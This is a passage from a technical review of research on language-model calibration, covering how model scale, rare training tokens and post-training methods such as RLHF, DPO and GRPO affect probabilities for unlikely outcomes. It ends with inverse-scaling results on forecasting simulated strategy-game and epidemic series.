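Early evidence suggested that size improves calibration. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) examined the probabilities that models assigned to the lettered options in multiple-choice questions. The largest models were generally well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions.

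Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that size had almost no effect on calibration when base models answered in their own words. They tested models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. For each question, they drew 50 responses and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence and compared it with how often that group's answer was right.

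Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Developers rarely publish full training details, so Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a proxy for scale, and found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error. They note that this differs from the earlier multiple-choice results. The difference may be because small models have trouble matching an answer to its letter, which would hurt their calibration only in the multiple-choice format.

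Their theory explains why training on tokens might produce calibrated answers at all. Take the questions on which a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer, and suppose that answer is right only 60% of the time. Multiply the probability of every wording of that answer by 0.64, and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The answer now has a probability of 60%, and the log loss falls by 0.023 nats per question. In general, such an adjustment replaces the probability *p(z)* of each possible response *z* with

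$$p'(z) \propto \begin{cases} p(z)\,e^{\tau(c)} & \text{if } z \text{ expresses the top answer}\\ p(z) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where *c* is the model's confidence in its top answer and *τ(c)* is a number between −1 and 1 that depends only on *c*. The paper proves that a model's confidence in its top answers is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

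The next step is to assume that pretraining has already made any adjustment that would lower the model's loss and that the model could easily learn. There is only a partial proof of this, but it is plausible because developers watch the loss on text held out from training and stop before it starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers, by contrast, often keep training for accuracy after the loss on held-out images has begun to rise, which may be why some classifiers are badly overconfident.

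A model writes one token at a time, so making it less likely to answer "Paris" means changing probabilities from the first token. The right change depends on how likely the model is to end up answering "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small additional circuit can make the adjustment if estimates of this likelihood are available throughout the response. They therefore expect the adjustment to be easy to learn, and the model to be calibrated, wherever its own distribution of answers is easy to predict from the question alone, even if the correct answer is hard to predict.

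To test this, they trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the model's distribution of answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Where the add-on predicted well, the base model's calibration error tended to be low. Prediction is much harder when a model reasons step by step, because the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't yet written, and the base models were indeed poorly calibrated in that case. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up well under 100% of the 50 responses, so they were underconfident. Post-training also often left models miscalibrated, usually by making them overconfident.

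This theory does not include model size, which is consistent with the results. But neither the theory nor the experiments establish much about small probabilities. On a yes-or-no question about a 1% event, the top answer should be "no" with 99% probability, so checking the top answer would in principle check the rare one too. But with 50 responses, there is a 61% chance that a 1% answer never appears, and the calibration measure smooths over a range of about 5 percentage points, so it could not distinguish 1% from 0.1%.

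When a question has many possible answers, the method doesn't check the unlikely ones. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect the probabilities of all these answers to be calibrated, because correcting every one would involve too many possible adjustments for a model to learn. They also expect calibration only on questions that resemble the training data, and say it probably won't hold on TruthfulQA.

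### Words that appear only once

More training text gives a model more examples of each rare word, but it also contains new rare words. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, use this to explain an error that shrinks only slowly as models get larger.

One test compares a model's average log loss on human-written text with its entropy, which is its average log loss on text it generates itself. If the model matched human writing perfectly, the two would be equal. In base models, the entropy starts close to the log loss but rises as the generated text gets longer, and at high entropy the text becomes incoherent.

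Cao and colleagues study a simplified model that stores how often each token occurred in its training data and generates tokens with the same frequencies. The data follow a power law, in which the *i*-th most common token has a probability *p<sub>i</sub>* proportional to 1/*i<sup>α</sup>*. A lower *α* means a heavier tail, so that rare tokens make up more of the text. In a training set of *m* tokens, the expected number of distinct tokens that occur exactly once is

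$$\mathbb{E}[K_1] = \sum_i m\,p_i\,(1-p_i)^{m-1}$$

Each of these tokens accounts for 1/*m* of the training data, so the simplified model generates one of them with probability *K*<sub>1</sub>/*m* at each step. For large *m*, this probability is on average

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[K_1]}{m} \approx C_\alpha\, m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

where *C<sub>α</sub>* depends only on *α*. The exponent comes from the fact that tokens seen about once have probabilities near 1/*m*. Under the power law, their rank *i* is then roughly proportional to *m*<sup>1/α</sup>, and so is their number. Dividing by *m* gives the result.

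If *α* is 1.5, ten times as much data cuts the share of once-seen tokens by 54%. If *α* is 1.1, it cuts the share by only 19%, and as *α* approaches 1, the share hardly falls.

In the simplified model, generating a once-seen token derails everything that follows and raises the entropy by a fixed amount. If this happens with a small probability *q* at each step, the chance that the text has derailed by step *t* is about *qt*. The excess entropy therefore grows with the text's length, and at any given length it is proportional to *q*. More data reduces this excess only as fast as it reduces the share of once-seen tokens.

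To test the prediction, the paper measures the gap between entropy and log loss in four families of base models, with up to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems. The exponents below describe how the gap changes with model size, assuming training data grows in proportion. An exponent of −0.33 means that a model ten times larger has a 53% smaller gap.

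| Text | Measured *α* | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| Short stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| Program code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

As predicted, the error falls faster for code than for prose, although the formula strictly applies only when *α* is above 1, which excludes the Wikipedia articles. With an exponent of −0.10, reducing the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. With the newer families' exponent of −0.13 for prose, a model ten times larger has a gap about 26% smaller.

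Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three kinds of text are too few to establish the relationship firmly. They suspect that the newer families do better because of changes in their training data, but most developers haven't published the details needed to check. The simplified model also applies only loosely to real ones. The measured values of *α* describe single words, while a real model learns from phrases and ideas, which Cao and colleagues assume have similarly heavy tails.

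These results are compatible with the good average calibration that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found. They tested predictions on human-written text, whereas the entropy error builds up when a model continues its own text. The entropy study therefore doesn't show that a model's probability for a rare event is too high or too low, but it gives a reason to expect slow progress on things that appear only once or twice in the training data, however large that data is. Some rare events appear that seldom, but others, such as airliner crashes, are widely reported.

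### Improbable and impossible events

A forecaster needs to separate events that are merely unlikely from those that cannot happen. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested whether base models give higher probabilities to sentences about the former. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, with 154 pairs in English and 57 in Mandarin. One set of English sentences describes who or what discovered the cure for a disease:

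- "Doctor" is possible and typical.
- "Guest" is possible but untypical, and has little to do with medicine.
- "Medication" is impossible, but fits the topic.
- "Stamp" is impossible and doesn't fit the topic.

A model gets a pair right if it gives the possible sentence the higher probability. Models from ten families nearly always gave sentences like the one with "doctor" a higher probability than those like the one with "stamp". On pairs like "guest" and "medication", every model scored between 17% and 43% in English, which is worse than random guessing. The best score on the equivalent comparison in Mandarin was 50%.

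Michaelov and colleagues then examined the effect of scale in ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 points during training. These are the scores of five of them at the end of training:

| Parameters | "Doctor" over "medication" | "Guest" over "medication" |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 61% | 30% |
| 70 million | 73% | 38% |
| 410 million | 88% | 28% |
| 1.4 billion | 90% | 25% |
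| 12 billion | 92% | 29% |

Larger models became much better at preferring typical events, but no better at preferring untypical events to impossible ones. On this harder comparison, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 46% before any training, 37% after 2,000 steps and 29% at the end. Training apparently strengthened the association between cures and medication more than it taught the model that medication doesn't discover anything.

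In some families, smaller models did better on the harder comparison. The three smallest BLOOM models scored 41% to 43%, while the two largest scored 36% and 38%. The smallest XGLM model scored 33% and the larger ones 25% to 30%. mGPT scored 37% with 1.3 billion parameters and 30% with 13 billion. But with 154 pairs, each score has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and the larger of the two OLMo 2 models did better. The evidence that larger models do no better is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do worse.

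The impossible sentences are all impossible in the same way, because a lifeless thing does what only a living one can do. Sentences with more frequent words also tended to get higher probabilities, which may have affected some comparisons. More importantly, a sentence's probability measures how likely someone is to write it, and people may write odd or figurative sentences about medication more often than they mention guests who discover cures. The study shows that a model can get better at predicting text without getting better at ranking unlikely events. It doesn't show how a model would answer if someone asked for the probabilities of those events.

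### Stated confidence and accuracy

When models state their confidence as a number, their calibration can improve with size even though the number hardly changes. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested eleven models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science problems, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. All eleven were instruction-tuned, so the results reflect more than pretraining.

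Whatever a model's size, its median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on both sets of questions. Accuracy, however, rose steeply, as the Qwen2.5 models illustrate:

| Parameters | ARC accuracy | ARC calibration error | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 34% | 0.497 | 22% | 0.631 |
| 1.5 billion | 67% | 0.210 | 43% | 0.412 |
| 3 billion | 75% | 0.229 | 59% | 0.389 |
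| 7 billion | 88% | 0.043 | 69% | 0.211 |
| 14 billion | 92% | 0.023 | 79% | 0.129 |

Shen concludes that the larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy had caught up with their confidence, not because they had become more cautious. Their confidence also didn't separate right answers from wrong ones much better than the smaller models' did. When a right answer and a wrong answer were compared at random, models below 2 billion parameters had higher confidence in the right one about 50% of the time, counting ties as half, and the largest models did at most 66% of the time. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters answered 89% of the science questions correctly but scored only 51% on this measure. Rewording the prompt for three of the models left their median confidence at 90% to 95%.

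None of the studies in this section scored forecasts of real-world rare events. Kadavath et al., Nakkiran et al. and Shen used ordinary questions with settled answers, while Ravanbakhsh et al. and Cao et al. measured predictions of text. Michaelov et al. came closest, but they had no event frequencies to compare with the models' probabilities. The claims about forecasting that follow are therefore inferences.

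If calibration improves only because accuracy rises, it should stop improving once accuracy reaches its limit. Suppose even the best possible forecaster could predict the direction of some market correctly only 60% of the time. A model that always assigns 90% probability to its predictions would be at least 30 percentage points overconfident, however large it was.

When an event happens 1% of the time, a model of any size can be right 99% of the time by always answering "no". If it states 90% confidence in each "no", it implies a 10% chance of the event, ten times the true rate. Accuracy has almost no room to rise, and a rise would only widen the gap between accuracy and confidence, so the stated confidence would have to change. A larger model might well give a better number when asked for the probability of the event instead of its confidence in an answer. Comparing the forecasts of models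 of different sizes, as Merrill and colleagues did with Llama 3.1, tests this more directly.

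## Post-training: what human feedback and reinforcement learning do to small probabilities

In pretraining, a model's loss falls when its probabilities match how often words occur. Most post-training instead raises the probability of answers that people or automatic checks approve of. An unlikely answer can then lose most of its probability, even if the base model had that probability right.

### How a reward sharpens the distribution of answers

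Suppose a base model gives each possible answer *y* to a question the probability *π*<sub>0</sub>(*y*), and each answer earns a reward *r*(*y*). RLHF usually looks for new probabilities *π*(*y*) that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and *β* sets how heavily that counts. Putting both sums under one logarithm gives

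$$\beta\ln Z-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)},\qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where *Z* is the constant that makes the *π*\*(*y*) add up to 1. The remaining sum is again a divergence, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when *π* equals *π*\*. The best new distribution therefore gives each answer its old probability times exp(*r*/*β*), rescaled. Nakkiran and colleagues use the same kind of reweighting in their theory of base models, but here the weights depend only on the reward.

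With two possible answers, the odds of the less rewarded one shrink by a factor of exp(gap/*β*), where the gap is the difference in reward:

| Old probability | Gap of *β* | Gap of 2*β* | Gap of 4*β* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 12% | 1.8% |
| 30% | 14% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 0.37% | 0.14% | 0.02% |

At a gap of 2*β*, the 30% answer loses far more percentage points than the 1% answer. But if 1% was correct, the 1% answer's probability ends up at one-seventh of what it should be.

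The reward gap between the two answers can be larger for rarer events. Suppose a model forecasts "yes" or "no" and receives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. For an event with probability *q*, the average reward is 1 − *q* for "no" and *q* for "yes", so the gap is 1 − 2*q*. That is 0.4 for a 30% event and 0.98 for a 1% event. If *β* is 0.2, a calibrated base model's probability of answering "yes" falls from 30% to 5.5% for the first event, and from 1% to 0.0075%, about 130 times too low, for the second.

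Real training stops short of this optimum, and human raters may not reward the likelier answer. If they prefer vivid warnings, the model learns to give the unlikely answer more often. More importantly, the calculation is about how often a model gives an answer, and its result may not apply to the probabilities a model states. When a user asks for a number, training favours whichever answer, such as "1%" or "5%", earned more reward, which could move the stated probability up or down.

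Tests show the effect on sampled answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared base and instruct versions of three models on five target distributions, with 200 draws for each. The share of probability that would have to move for the draws to match the target averaged about 0.2 for all three base models. For the instruct versions, it averaged 0.34 for Llama 3.1, 0.45 for Mistral and 0.54 for Qwen2.5.

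Reward maximisation can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral's developers say they trained that instruct model with supervised fine-tuning and without RLHF. Training on selected responses apparently does similar damage by itself. Not all further training does this damage, since a version of Qwen2.5 further pretrained on code sampled no worse than the base model. The damage may be reversible. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning on synthetic distributions substantially improved sampling in 12 models.

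### Base and post-trained models on exam questions

The best-known evidence on calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report, which includes calibration plots from before and after post-training. On multiple-choice questions, the base model was well calibrated and the post-trained model was clearly worse. The major developers did not publish such plots with later releases, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, so newer evidence comes mainly from models with public weights.

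Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral: the base model, a version with supervised instruction tuning, and that tuned version after further training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits their theory, because instruction tuning, like pretraining, minimises a proper loss and DPO doesn't. But instruction data consists of selected answers, so matching its frequencies doesn't guarantee calibration on other questions.

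Results on Olmo 2, a model whose developers released a version from every training stage, suggest that instruction tuning harms calibration. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter versions on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that models answer in their own words. They measured confidence both by averaging the probabilities of the answer's tokens and by asking the model to state its confidence. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) after each stage.

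| Last stage of training | Token probabilities | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 0.163 | 0.300 |
| DPO | 0.196 | 0.227 |
| RLVR | 0.212 | 0.205 |

All three versions had worse-calibrated token probabilities than the base model, and the error grew at each stage. The error in stated confidence fell over the same stages, so neither measure alone is enough to judge how DPO and RLVR affected calibration.

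Tan and colleagues also showed that the base model still provides a good estimate of whether its post-trained version is right. When they used the base model to compute the probabilities of the tokens in the final Olmo 2 model's answers, the ECE fell from 0.212 to 0.027. A simple linear map from the post-trained model's internal state to the base model's did nearly as well, with an ECE of 0.031, so post-training had not erased the information.

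Larger models were better calibrated in this test, but post-training still greatly increased their calibration error. For instruct versions of Qwen2.5, the ECE of the token probabilities on TriviaQA fell from 0.341 with 7 billion parameters to 0.209 with 72 billion. When the matching base models scored the same answers, the ECE fell from 0.112 to 0.044. The post-trained model's error was about three times the base model's at the smaller size and nearly five times at the larger.

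A multiple-choice test gives a more favourable picture of size. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, used MMLU, a set of questions from 57 subjects with four options each. They tried the instruct models both with a plain prompt and in chat format, where markers show which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. These are the ECEs of the token probabilities:

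| Model | Base | Instruct, plain prompt | Instruct, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training made every model more accurate but worse calibrated. It raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 13 percentage points on average, and the chat format added nearly 3 more. Within each family, the larger model's total increase was at most about half the smaller model's. This gives some reason to expect less harm to calibration in larger models, though the comparison covers only three families, and their developers may have trained the two sizes differently.

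Unlike most such tests, this one scores the probabilities of all four options, including the three wrong ones, so it covers many low probabilities. But because it uses ten equal-width bins, it can't show whether an option given 0.1% should have been given 1%.

### Asking for a number

Asking a post-trained model how confident it is seems to recover some of the lost calibration. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, a 2023 paper by Tian and colleagues showed that instruction-tuned models' stated confidence is better calibrated than their token probabilities. In newer results from Tan and colleagues, stated confidence had the lower ECE in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, but it was still poorly calibrated, with ECEs from 0.15 to 0.48.

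Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found no such advantage. They tested base and instruct versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three multiple-choice datasets. After instruction tuning, the ECE of the token probabilities rose in all nine comparisons. The ECE of stated confidence fell in six of the nine, but it was never lower than the ECE of the same model's token probabilities.

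Their figures also help explain why the calibration of stated confidence sometimes improves. Post-training raised average confidence in all nine comparisons, whatever happened to accuracy. On easy science questions, Llama 3.1's average rose from 49% to 90% while its accuracy stayed at 82%. The base model's confidence had been far too low, so the ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.085. On MMLU, average confidence rose by a similar amount, from 48% to 92%, but accuracy was only 68% after tuning, and the ECE rose from 0.166 to 0.237. The improvement on the science questions therefore seems to have been partly luck, because the new level of confidence happened to suit easy questions.

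Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found much worse calibration when they asked for confidence in each of the four options in turn. The average ECE of the stated percentages was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the instruct models in chat format. Only a quarter of the options are right, so an error that large means the instruct models often expressed high confidence in wrong ones, which can't be detected by asking only about the model's chosen answer.

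They attribute this partly to models rating an answer as more likely to be correct when it appears as their own. They placed the same answer in either the user's message or the assistant's, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. The stated probability averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's message. The difference was 35 points for the larger Qwen3 model and under 2 for the larger Llama. If this carries over to forecasting, a model asked to rate its own answer "the dam will hold" may imply a lower chance of failure than one asked for that chance directly.

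Leng and colleagues, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found in 2025 that the reward models used in RLHF tend to give higher scores to highly confident responses, whether or not they are correct. For a rare event, that could favour "this will almost certainly not happen" over "there is about a 1% chance".

Asking a model about several outcomes together may improve its calibration. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), models that spread probabilities over the possible answers were significantly better calibrated than models that gave a single answer with a confidence score. The first format is closer to forecasting, where unlikely outcomes need their own probabilities.

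### Why a right-or-wrong reward discourages doubt

RLVR can produce overconfidence more simply, without biased raters. Suppose a model has two candidate answers to a mathematics problem, and on similar problems the first is right 60% of the time and the second 40%. If the model gives them in those proportions, its average reward is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If it always gives the first, its average reward is 0.60. Adding "I'm only 60% sure" changes neither figure, because the reward depends only on the final answer. "I don't know" gets zero reward, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing is always at least as good.

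Without a term that rewards variety, a model can earn the full reward by putting all its probability on one correct response. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the optimum requires this, but if several responses are correct, any mixture of them also earns the full reward. Certainty is justified on problems that the model always gets right, but it does harm when the concentration on one answer carries over to new problems that the model gets wrong, which Ma and colleagues also expect.

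They measured this on Qwen3-8B, which they trained on mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong reward and tested on competition problems from AIME24. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. ECE can fall because a model becomes more accurate, so they counted only the bins in which confidence exceeded accuracy. That overconfidence error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Qwen3-8B had already been through post-training, and most of its overconfidence therefore existed before this round of RLVR. Similarly, the RLVR stage in Olmo 2 raised the ECE of the token probabilities by 0.016, half as much as DPO had.

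Reasoning before answering can have the opposite effect. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruct models that reason step by step were underconfident on grade-school mathematics, as base models were, but overconfident on harder competition problems. This could matter for rare events if someone estimates a probability by sampling a model's answers and counting them. If 5% of the model's chains of reasoning go wrong and end in "yes", the estimate will be at least 5%, even if the event's true chance is 1%.

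Rewards can include a calibration term, and the section on correcting and training models covers how well this works. But a reward that favours honest probabilities isn't enough if the training algorithm distorts it. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of uncertain events, using the log score of each forecast as the reward. They compared several algorithms, including GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Ma and colleagues used.

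GRPO draws a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Responses with a positive result then become more likely. The division causes the problem, which is easy to see when all the forecasts in the group are close to some value *p*. If the true chance is *q*, the average push towards higher forecasts is proportional to

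$$\frac{q}{p}-\frac{1-q}{1-p}\quad\text{without the division,}\qquad\qquad q-(1-q)\quad\text{with it.}$$

The first expression is zero when *p* equals *q*, so training settles on the true chance. When both are 1%, an event raises the forecast 99 times as much as a non-event lowers it, which offsets non-events being 99 times as common. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two changes equal in size. The second expression is therefore negative whenever *q* is below 50%, so training keeps lowering the forecast, however low it already is.

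The experiments match this. Bereket and Leskovec simulated 10,000 yes-or-no outcomes in 20 categories, each with its own true rate, and allowed forecasts from 1% to 99%. GRPO drove the forecast to 1% for every category with a true rate below 50% and to 99% for every category above it, so an event with a 40% chance would have got the same forecast as one with a 1% chance. Two other common algorithms, PPO and RLOO, produced well-calibrated forecasts, as did GRPO without the division.

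Qwen3-4B behaved similarly when trained to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29 with GRPO and at most 0.04 with the alternatives. Accuracy was 67% or 68% in every case, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the worse calibration. Ordinary mathematics problems don't raise this difficulty, because the right answer to each is always the same.

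### From exam questions to uncertain outcomes

The same distinction limits what we can infer about rare events from the exam results. A model that learns more can justifiably move its probabilities on an exam question towards 0 or 100%, but no improvement justifies going below 1% for a dam whose true chance of failing is 1%. A model that is overconfident on trivia might be bad at estimating how often its own answers are right, which could be a separate skill from estimating how often dams fail.

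Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) ran a more direct test with survey data in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*. Their test set contained 160,000 people from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. They gave 17 models ten facts about a person, such as age and sex, and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. People with the same ten characteristics can have very different incomes, so a good forecaster must often give an intermediate probability.

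The researchers first offered the two answers as options A and B and compared their token probabilities. Base models mostly gave scores near 50%, which overstated the uncertainty, while instruct models often gave scores near 0% or 100%. The base version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters was underconfident by 7 percentage points on average, and its instruct version was overconfident by 22. The two versions ranked people by income equally well, so post-training had made the scores more extreme without making them more informative. ECE rose in six of the eight pairs of base and instruct models.

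Instruct models' scores remained extreme even when Cruz and colleagues withheld most of the facts. Almost nobody's income can be predicted from little more than their place of birth and race, so a calibrated model would give nearly everyone a similar score. Across these experiments, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.02 to 0.06 for base models and 0.16 to 0.41 for instruct models. The sharpening effect therefore extends beyond exam questions to outcomes that really are uncertain.

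Asking for a probability between 0 and 1 changed the results considerably:

| Model | Base, options A and B | Instruct, options A and B | Base, stated number | Instruct, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
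| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

Asking for a number gave a lower ECE than the A-or-B format for eight of the nine instruct models in the study. GPT-4o mini improved most in relative terms, from 0.24 to 0.05. This supports the advice to ask post-trained models for a number, but it doesn't show that post-training makes the number better calibrated. With that format, the instruct version had a lower ECE than its base version in only four of the eight pairs. Larger models weren't reliably better calibrated with the A-or-B format either, and differences between model families were larger than those between sizes.

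High incomes weren't rare in this test, however. Two Gemma instruct models predicted one for everyone and were right 37% of the time, so about 37% of the people earned more than $50,000. At a much lower base rate, sharpening could help at first, because a base model that leans towards 50% might give a 1% event a probability of 30%. By the formula above, a reward gap of about 3.7*β* would lower that to 1%. A larger gap would push it too low, and nothing in the reward makes training stop at 1%.

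It is therefore reasonable to expect post-training to lower the probabilities of rare outcomes when researchers sample answers or read them from token probabilities, though not necessarily to make those probabilities less accurate. These studies don't establish whether post-training raises or lowers the probabilities that models state. Merrill and colleagues' comparison of base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 on epidemics is more relevant to rare events, since it concerns forecasts of extreme values. The success with incomes is, by itself, weak evidence of accuracy on rare events, because even the lowest error of any language model on that task, GPT-4o mini's 0.05, is five times the size of a 1% probability.

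## Simulated growth that may reverse: where more capable models forecast worse

Language models do better on most tasks as they grow larger. Researchers call the exceptions inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a contest to find such tasks, in which entrants tested their submissions on GPT-3 models of different sizes. One task, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether someone was right to take a bet. Larger models increasingly answered according to how the bet turned out and ignored the odds.

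Many of these trends later reversed. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models on eleven of the contest's tasks. Performance fell with size and then rose again on six of them, and kept falling on four. GPT-4 later reversed the trend on Hindsight Neglect. But a U-shaped trend doesn't mean that models have solved the task. On many of these tasks, the largest model still did no better than the smallest, and even the best model was often close to chance.

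Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models were worse at forecasting quantities that grow fast and may then collapse (inverse scaling). The errors are in the upper tail, so they are directly relevant to how well models judge extreme outcomes.

### A strategy game

The first experiment uses FreeCiv, an open-source game in which civilisations build cities and fight each other. Merrill and colleagues had computer players compete, paused the games, and described the state of each in a report of about 350 lines. In their sample report, which stops at turn 60, one civilisation's treasury grew from 148 to 279 over the last 20 turns. If it kept growing by the same percentage, it would pass 12,000 by turn 180. But wars and conquests interrupt growth, and in 91% of the games the treasury ended more than 40% below its peak.

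The language models read a report and gave five quantiles, from p10 to p90, for the future value of a civilisation's treasury, territory, population, number of cities, number of technologies or overall score. They answered about 330 questions at each of seven horizons. The researchers scored the answers with the CRPS, which has no upper limit, and averaged each model's scores.

They then calculated the rank correlation between 28 models' capability and their average scores. A correlation of +1 would mean that more capable models always forecast better, and −1 that they always forecast worse. The correlation was +0.67 at the shortest horizon, −0.36 at the fifth, and −0.42 at the seventh. The 95% interval for the last figure, −0.72 to −0.02, only just excludes zero.

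The researchers also sorted the six quantities by how often they declined in the games, before looking at any correlation for a single quantity:

| Quantity | How often it falls | Correlation at the longest horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | by over 40% from its peak in 91% of games | −0.46 |
| Territory | in 35–48% of games | −0.36 |
| Population | in 35–48% of games | −0.12 |
| Number of cities | in 35–48% of games | −0.10 |
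| Overall score | protected from long declines | +0.12 |
| Number of technologies | never | +0.22 |

The correlation is negative for the four quantities that often fall and positive for the other two, but only the treasury's is statistically significant by itself. In the main text, the chance of this exact split is given as 1 in 64, as if each sign were a coin toss. According to an appendix, the true chance is higher because the same models made all the forecasts about the same games. The combined correlation for the four quantities that often fall is −0.50, but without the treasury it is only −0.26, which could easily be due to chance.

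To find out which part of the forecasts caused the loss, Merrill and colleagues scored each quantile separately with the pinball loss. On the quantities that can fall, the correlation for the p90 went from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest, while the correlation for the p10 hardly changed. More capable models also left wider gaps between their p10 and p50 and between their p50 and p90. This fits the researchers' explanation that a more capable model picks up the growth and raises its median and p90 accordingly, but keeps its p10 low. If the treasury then collapses, the p10 is nearly right and the p90 is far too high.

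The more capable models score so poorly because some of their p90s were far above the outcome. The models' p90s weren't too high in general, since fewer than nine in ten outcomes fell below them.

### Epidemics and straight lines

A strategy game has many moving parts, so Merrill and colleagues next turned to a simple simulated epidemic. The SIR model divides a population of *N* people into those who are susceptible (*S*), infected (*I*) and recovered (*R*). Each day,

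$$\text{new infections} = \beta\,\frac{S\,I}{N}, \qquad \text{recoveries} = \gamma\, I$$

where *β* measures how easily the disease spreads and *γ* is the share of infected people who recover in a day. The program moves the newly infected from *S* to *I* and the newly recovered from *I* to *R*, then repeats the calculation for the next day.

At first almost everyone is susceptible, so the number of infected people multiplies by about 1 + *β* − *γ* each day. With *β* at 0.41 and *γ* at 0.15, typical values in the experiment, the epidemic grows by 26% a day, doubling every three days. As fewer people remain susceptible, each infected person infects fewer others, and daily infections eventually peak and decline. On a random day between 70 and 149, a public-health intervention cuts *β* by 30% to 70%. The program also adds random noise to the daily counts.

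The researchers generated 50 of these epidemics. The models saw the first 60 days of each as a bare list of numbers, with no mention of disease, and forecast the daily count 30 to 210 days later. Across 27 models, the correlation between capability and performance was −0.62.

The control series grow in a straight line, drop suddenly and then resume the same upward trend. More capable models forecast these series better, with a correlation of +0.61 across 30 models. The correlation was +0.70 in another version, where the series never recovered from the drop. A sudden drop is therefore not enough to produce inverse scaling.

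The paper is inconsistent about the size of this contrast. The control's correlation is "null at all horizons" in one appendix and +0.52 in another. None of these figures suggests inverse scaling on straight lines, but the gap between −0.62 and +0.61 shouldn't be taken as a precise measure of the effect of fast growth.

Missing a reversal causes a much larger forecast error when growth is fast. Extending a straight line past a drop gives an error of roughly the size of the drop. But if a forecaster assumes that a count will keep doubling every three days for 210 days, the forecast is 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹, times the starting count.

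The reversal was also more predictable than the word "intervention" suggests, because in many of the series a careful forecaster could have seen signs that the growth was ending. In a population of 500,000, with every other setting in the middle of its published range, daily infections peak on about day 66, before the earliest possible intervention, because the disease is running out of people to infect. By day 60, daily growth has already slowed from 26% to about 17%. Faster epidemics peak within the 60 days that the models saw.

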